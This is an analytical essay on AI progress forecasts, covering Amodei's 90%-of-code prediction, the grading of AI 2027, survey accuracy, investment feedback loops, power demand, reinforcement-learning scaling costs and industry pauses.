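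*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* blames the method. Multiplying five guesses works well if each is off by a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. It fails if one guess has no basis in reality. One of Cotra's anchors was the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, most of which took place in nematode worms. The essay judges Yudkowsky's forecast more accurate, though he had argued for earlier dates without such a model.

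It is too early to say who is right. Events have tested Cotra's growth rate but not her date for transformative AI, which hasn't arrived. AI might also match human abilities years before it transforms the economy. Alexander finds the 2050s implausible partly because most forecasters now give earlier dates, but those forecasts are untested too. A better reason to doubt the 2050s is that a later version of the model gives 2030 when it uses the measured growth rates.

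### When will AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei made his forecast at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was more careful about the following months, saying that after a year "we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still specify what they wanted.

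He didn't say whose code he meant. In *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, Fore (2025) took him to mean everyone's code. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) judged Amodei's forecast by Anthropic's code alone, which is the most generous reading. It estimated that after seven months AI was writing about half of the lines that the company merged, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Amodei had told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding "on many teams". The estimate relied partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't check it.

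In January 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing over 90% of the software behind new versions of Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). But its figure for all merged code was just over 80% in May, 14 months after Amodei's forecast. Amodei had expected the forecast to come true within three to six months, but by that measure it still had not, even at Anthropic.

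Redwood Research also scored the forecast. It estimated that Amodei's words implied a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A sceptic who had put failure at 80% would have beaten him modestly, by log₂(0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits, where one bit means having given the outcome twice the probability. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei hadn't plainly admitted the miss, since Anthropic gains from seeming to be right about fast progress.

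There is no good count of how much code AI writes in general. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post whose author had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, concluded without offering data that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines by then. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Redwood guessed that even if AI did write 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive as without it.

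### The community's forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Of the groups whose forecasts have been checked, this one comes closest to representing San Francisco opinion, although probably few of its members have run an AI laboratory.

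| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
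| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents predicted test results well, but the economy and public opinion badly. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion. People with short timelines expected barely half the actual revenue, even though they are often accused of overestimating how useful AI is.

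Forecasts sometimes underestimated agents' test scores and overestimated their practical use. Scores on OSWorld, which tests how well an agent uses a computer, rose faster than the respondents expected. But assistants that could order food or book trips struggled to find users in 2025. Some predictions for that year also failed. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by December, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

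The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's outcomes about as accurately as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The *AI 2027* team also took part. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo and one co-author did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than happened.

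### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives each prediction a pace, which is 100% if reality keeps up with the scenario and 50% if it moves half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.

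The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. The February figure averages categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the authors attribute this low score mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

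By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But the calculation no longer included the predictions for late-2025 computing power or mid-2025 test scores, among them the score for software repairs, one of the clearest misses. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't show that reality was catching up with the scenario. The forecasters admitted other misses, including public concern about AI, which they called their biggest error, and a national Chinese AI effort that hadn't appeared.

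If progress continues at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, the time from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to each event should be the predicted time divided by that fraction. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, or months 21 to 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 90%, from spring 2027 to spring 2028. These dates assume that one pace applies to everything, but a laboratory's revenue can be on schedule while its agents are years from running its research.

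So far, AI progress has been slower than in the scenario but a little faster than its authors expected when they published it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the scenario used the date that was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, the authors expected the superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than the scenario's date of March 2027, or after roughly 41 months instead of 23, which is 56% of the scenario's pace.

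Results at the end of 2026 should distinguish more clearly between the *AI 2027* forecast and the experts' forecasts. According to its authors' model, a world on the *AI 2027* schedule would by then have an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks. The panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to rise from 3.1 hours in May to 120 by the end of December. METR's tasks are too short to confirm a result near 120 hours.

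### What a list of forecasts leaves out

In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI in a post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", then listed exceptions, such as American limits on chip exports, which the post predicted for 2024 but which came in 2022. The post was impressive, but Alexander was introducing a scenario he had helped Kokotajlo write. People also remember forecasts that came true and rarely reread the others. If a hundred people each publish a scenario with a 5% chance of looking prophetic by luck, about five will succeed.

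The table leaves out forecasts that are too vague to grade. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, as Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reports. He hedged twice and didn't define development, so he could hardly be wrong. Sceptics make vague forecasts too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027, but people will be able to disagree about what counts as "meaningfully". A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* made a similar complaint about the scenario's claim that a model was "aligned", which nobody can grade until something goes wrong.

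A group can also look skilled because it was right about a single trend. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave the four AI results probabilities two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. All four results depended on language models improving quickly. Treated as one result, they favour the specialists by about 3 to 1, whereas multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1. The hydrogen forecast favours the superforecasters. The same caution applies to a community that has predicted fast progress since 2020, because each new record partly confirms the same prediction again.

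### How much weight to give insiders

For test scores over the next two years, people who follow AI closely deserve more weight than superforecasters without special knowledge, who have guessed low several times. But they may not deserve more weight than a forecast that extends current trends. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that did this, and there was no evidence that even the median forecast did, though the comparison covered all subjects, not just AI. Still, an insider who predicts a sharp departure from the trend should have to give a reason, such as an unreleased model that others can test.

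Insiders' dates for real-world use need a larger correction. At 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, something *AI 2027* placed two years away would take 27 to 34 months. Amodei's forecast was still unmet after more than twice the longest time he allowed, even judging by his own company's merged code. One forecast is too little evidence for a general correction to chief executives' dates, and the revenue figures are a reason not to assume that everything will arrive late.

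The record so far gives almost no reason to prefer insiders' or outsiders' forecasts of AGI. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, and in the 2025 survey, accuracy hardly depended on when respondents expected human-level machines. Outsiders have moved towards the insiders' dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that Metaculus forecasters put AGI 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. A revision that large suggests the old date was badly informed, though the new one could also be wrong.

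Waiting a few years may not settle the argument either. The superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and the specialists gave 9%. If he does, the specialists will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will be only slightly ahead, having given that outcome 99% to the specialists' 91%. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil put it around 20%, which allows a better test. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did.

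## Does the expectation fund the progress it predicts, and how long can that continue?

The expectation helps pay for the progress. Investors who think superintelligence is near give laboratories money for chips and researchers, the laboratories use both to train better models, and better models make the belief more plausible. The money speeds up research, but if today's methods can't lead to superintelligence, more money won't change that. Reinforcement learning on top of a finished model had also been an unusually cheap source of improvement, but it was becoming expensive by the end of 2025.

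### When a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists such as Harro van Lente and Mads Borup study how forecasts about science and technology change what people do. In van Lente's account, a promise becomes a requirement when enough people accept it. Once an industry agrees that some device will exist in five years, a company that isn't working on it looks negligent.

Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Chip companies later wrote roadmaps around the expected pace, so the makers of lenses and chemicals knew what they would have to deliver and when. These roadmaps may have helped the forecast come true, but the doubling had begun before anyone aimed for it.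 Expectation also wasn't enough to overcome a physical limit. Clock speeds had risen for decades too, but they stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, even though the industry wanted them as much as ever. Nobody can rerun the history of chips without the forecast, so people still disagree about how much it contributed.

AI companies are under similar pressure. A laboratory whose leaders privately expect superintelligence in 2045 may still have to buy chips as if it were coming in 2029, because otherwise its best researchers could leave for a rival long before anyone knows who was right. New data centres are therefore poor evidence for the forecast. If investors build them because they have heard the San Francisco Consensus, treating the construction as further evidence for it counts the same opinion twice.

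### What money can and can't buy

Suppose there is a chance q that current methods can produce superintelligence at all. Suppose also that, if they can, each serious attempt has a 1% chance of finding out how. The chance of success after N independent attempts is

q × (1 − 0.99ᴺ)

If q is 50%, a hundred attempts give a 32% chance of success and a thousand give almost 50%. Another tenfold increase in spending adds almost nothing, because the only doubt left is whether there is anything to find. Failures should also lower q, to 27% after 100 attempts and about 5% after 300. The numbers are invented and real attempts build on one another, but the example suggests that heavy spending makes the consensus easier to test, whereas an idea that nobody funds can stay plausible for decades.

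Like other AI laboratories, OpenAI spends most of its research computing power on experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this pattern at companies including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

Some predictions depend much more on human decisions than others. An executive who predicts that AI will write 90% of his company's code can help make that true by telling his engineers to use it. But superintelligence might require models that learn efficiently from experience, which he can't bring about by giving an order.

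### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a more hostile account of the loop. It describes "deep hype" as a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future. People can hardly check such a promise now, so investment can continue for much longer than it does with ordinary hype about a product, which buyers can soon test. The vagueness also helps attract money, because investors with quite different hopes can all back the same idea.

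The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that frightening forecasts help sustain the loop as well as hopeful ones, because a technology that might end humanity must be powerful, and the people who build it can present themselves as its guardians.

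When a forecast is vague, making enough money can even count as fulfilling it. The paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it generated at least $100 billion in profit. A company could earn that much by selling enough ordinary chatbots.

The paper describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure it. Its evidence is a selection of statements and documents from prominent people and companies, and this doesn't show that vaguer or earlier forecasts raise more money. The paper also assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. The claim that nobody can check the promises is truer of superintelligence than of the steps towards it. People have graded dated forecasts of test scores, revenue and AI-written code. One of the paper's examples, a 2011 estimate by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg that AGI had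 a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, will be checkable soon.

### Can revenue take over from belief?

At first, companies funded AI almost entirely on the expectation of future returns. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first three quarters of 2024 and were on course to spend more than $250 billion in 2025. Microsoft's AI revenue for 2024 was approaching $10 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet each reported billions.

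Customers have since begun to pay more, and the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025. This is better evidence of progress than investment, because most customers pay for what a model can do now. But the planned spending is far larger. In March 2026 Schmidt estimated that each gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion, including the hardware and software. A hundred gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, which he thought America could raise over five years. He thanked the finance people "for funding our dreams, whether they work or not" in the talk that The Singju Post transcribed.

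If that equipment lasted five years, replacing it would cost about $1 trillion a year, before electricity and salaries. The three companies' revenue would reach $973 billion by the end of 2030 if it doubled every year, but only $231 billion if it grew by 50% a year. Other companies would use the data centres too, so these three wouldn't have to cover the whole cost. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said on its podcast in 2025 that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year. He thought that would be incredibly hard to keep up, but that doubling every year until 2030 wasn't crazy. If growth fell to 50%, investors would have to cover a gap of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, just as the slowdown gave them reason to doubt the forecast.

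The laboratories can grow faster than the whole industry for a while. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will increase their share of the world's AI computing power over the next few years, after which continued scaling "would require an economic transformation". Suppose a laboratory has 10% of the world's AI chips, and its stock grows fivefold a year while the world's grows threefold. It would own every chip after four and a half years, and could then grow only as fast as the total supply.

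Sevilla's colleague Yafah Edelman expected the growth of training runs to slow even sooner. The computing power used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, partly because runs were getting longer. She thought their length would level off at three to six months, since companies want to release products quickly. Without longer runs, computing power grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year. Belief in rapid progress is also a reason to delay a run, because one that starts later can use better chips and methods and finish sooner.

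Edelman still expected a training run a thousand times larger than those of 2025 by the end of the decade. Training runs would have to grow roughly fourfold a year to reach that size, so companies would need to devote more of their chips to single runs, which she said they could do.

### The missing 92 gigawatts

Schmidt thinks electricity will limit AI before money does. His best-known figure is a shortage of 92 gigawatts of power in the United States by 2030, and in March 2026 he said he had given it in testimony to Congress. *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) doesn't include the figure, though it mentions single data centres of up to ten gigawatts and says that computing might need 100 times more energy. *Eric Schmidt says AI could eat 99% of the world's energy* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he told the committee to expect 29 gigawatts more by 2027 and another 67 by 2030, a total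 of 96. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) quotes him as saying three months later, in July 2025, that the country was "currently expected to need another 92 gigawatts". He named no source for the figure then or in March 2026.

The figure also changed meaning, from extra demand in July to a shortage by March. The two are equal only if nobody builds new supply.

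Schmidt's figure of 92 gigawatts looks high. Americans use roughly 460 gigawatts of electricity on average, so 92 gigawatts running constantly would be a fifth of the total, but Schmidt also said in March that data centres were expected to use 10%. According to R&D World, another witness at the 2025 hearing cited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures showing that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use up to 12% by 2028. At today's level of consumption, that is an increase of about 35 gigawatts. Two differences may explain part of the gap. Data centres don't always run at full power, so their capacity would have to grow by more than 35 gigawatts, and the laboratory's forecast ends two years before Schmidt's.

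Even the smaller figure, 35 gigawatts, would be hard to meet. Schmidt puts a nuclear plant at 1.5 gigawatts, so it would take about 23 plants, and he says the country is building one at most. Gas turbines, solar panels and batteries can supply some of the power, but new power lines need approval, which investors' belief in superintelligence can't secure.

### Why reasoning was cheap to improve

For a year or two, reinforcement learning let the laboratories avoid much of this cost. They had spent so little on reinforcement learning that they could increase that spending enormously without making their total budgets much larger. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model. OpenAI increased its reasoning training tenfold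 between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart.

That pace couldn't last, because reinforcement learning is part of total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* Suppose a laboratory starts with reinforcement learning at 1% of the largest training budget and increases it tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. Even with the budget growing fourfold a year, reinforcement learning would take up all of it in ten months, or in 15 months if it started at 0.1%. After that, it could grow only as fast as the budget. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth to slow within perhaps a year, and thought progress in reasoning might slow with it. But it added that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the gains, in which case progress could continue.

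Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes a similar argument about cost. The table follows his reasoning, with the cost of pretraining fixed at 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Rise in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. The first increase adds almost nothing to the total cost, while the last multiplies it by nine. Ord cites a chart from xAI that suggests its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Edelman disagreed and thought Grok 4's extra training had used less computing power than training the model it was built on. Ord believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far from that row in November 2025.

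### How much computing power does each gain take?

Ord also estimated what those increases achieve, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME mathematics competition, letting the model reason with 100 times as much computing power raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a fairly similar rise, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

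Ord notes that each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching the gain from such a jump through longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times as much computing power per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer reasoning does, it would take a millionfold increase. Ord calculates that such an increase from Grok 4 would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected another 10- or 100-fold increase to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which further gains would no longer be possible with little computing power.

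One reason for the inefficiency is that a model learns a little from every word it predicts during pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may receive only a single reward for a long attempt at a problem. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing power as pretraining.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the 10,000-fold figure depends on slopes estimated from a few points, on charts whose details outsiders don't know. A better training method can also change the slope. In one study of much smaller training runs, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computing power as a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient early on, when it cost almost nothing. These are good reasons to distrust the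 millionfold estimate, which multiplies several rough figures together. They don't affect the table, because buying ten times as much of something already expensive would still take a lot of money.

Epoch AI's other reply is that models are getting cheaper to run at a given level of ability. A model from April 2025 used 43 million output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while one from that December needed only 5 million. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

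Falling prices matter a great deal to a company that wants to use AI, but they lend less support to the San Francisco Consensus. The consensus concerns abilities that no model has yet, and their first users will pay the launch price. If the first agents able to replace an AI researcher cost more than the researcher, a laboratory wouldn't run a million of them that year, though it might two years later.

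### Is there a ceiling?

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve in which a model's score R depends on the computing power C spent on reinforcement learning:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power needed to achieve half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) instead fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points.

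It can be hard to tell the two shapes apart in time. With R₀ at 20%, A at 80% and B at 1, the S-curve gives scores of about 25%, 50% and 75% over two successive tenfold increases. Those points lie on a straight line, which predicts nearly 100% after the next tenfold increase, while the S-curve gives 79%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from one theory, as approximations that hold only locally. In the paper's tests, how well a fitted curve predicted later training depended on the training data and the subject.

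The most recent evidence shows gains continuing. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says its larger model's programming score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and its smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7 as Xiaomi spent more on reinforcement learning. These are Xiaomi's own figures and cover only programming. Progress at the frontier hasn't visibly slowed either, since the top score on Epoch's index has risen faster since August 2025 than before.

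So the slowdown that Epoch AI thought possible hadn't shown up in the scores by late 2026, though Ord had allowed for another jump or two. Better pretraining may also have helped. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 models on GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. It also claims that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. In the 2026 scaling study, a model's pretraining performance predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. Spending on one kind of training can therefore make the other more productive, but the laboratories now have to pay the full cost of both.

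### When the forecast defeats itself

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts if it alarms people enough. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress. By October, more than 1,300 laboratory employees and leaders had signed the letter making a similar appeal to the American government. Many of these people presumably want to slow AI down because they believe the forecast. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 would see much less need to act now.

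Pauses so far have been short. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted two weeks and covered only some of its training. At recent rates, even a complete halt of that length would reduce gains on Epoch's index by less than one point. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, other research used most of the freed chips. Pausing one model does little to slow a company that has other experiments waiting.

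One company would find it difficult to pause for longer on its own, since its rivals could take its customers and staff. That is a good reason to ask a government to act, but the same forecast can also persuade a government to speed up. Schmidt testified to Congress that AGI was approaching and that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. "We are in a race, and we must win," he wrote, and he asked for more federal spending on energy and the grid.

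The record score on Epoch's index in November is weak evidence that the calls to slow down hadn't yet had much effect, because developers may have done most of the work on the record-setting model before the autumn. Any effect on training should be easier to see in models released in 2027.

Pauses also make forecasts harder to grade. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2029 a 60% chance if nobody slows the companies down and a 20% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall forecast is 48%. If there is a slowdown and 2029 passes without superintelligence, the forecaster can say that the 60% forecast was never tested. That would be fair after a two-year halt to large training runs, but not after a two-week pause at one company. Forecasters should therefore say in advance how long a slowdown would have to last, and how many companies it would have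 to include, for the 20% forecast to apply instead.
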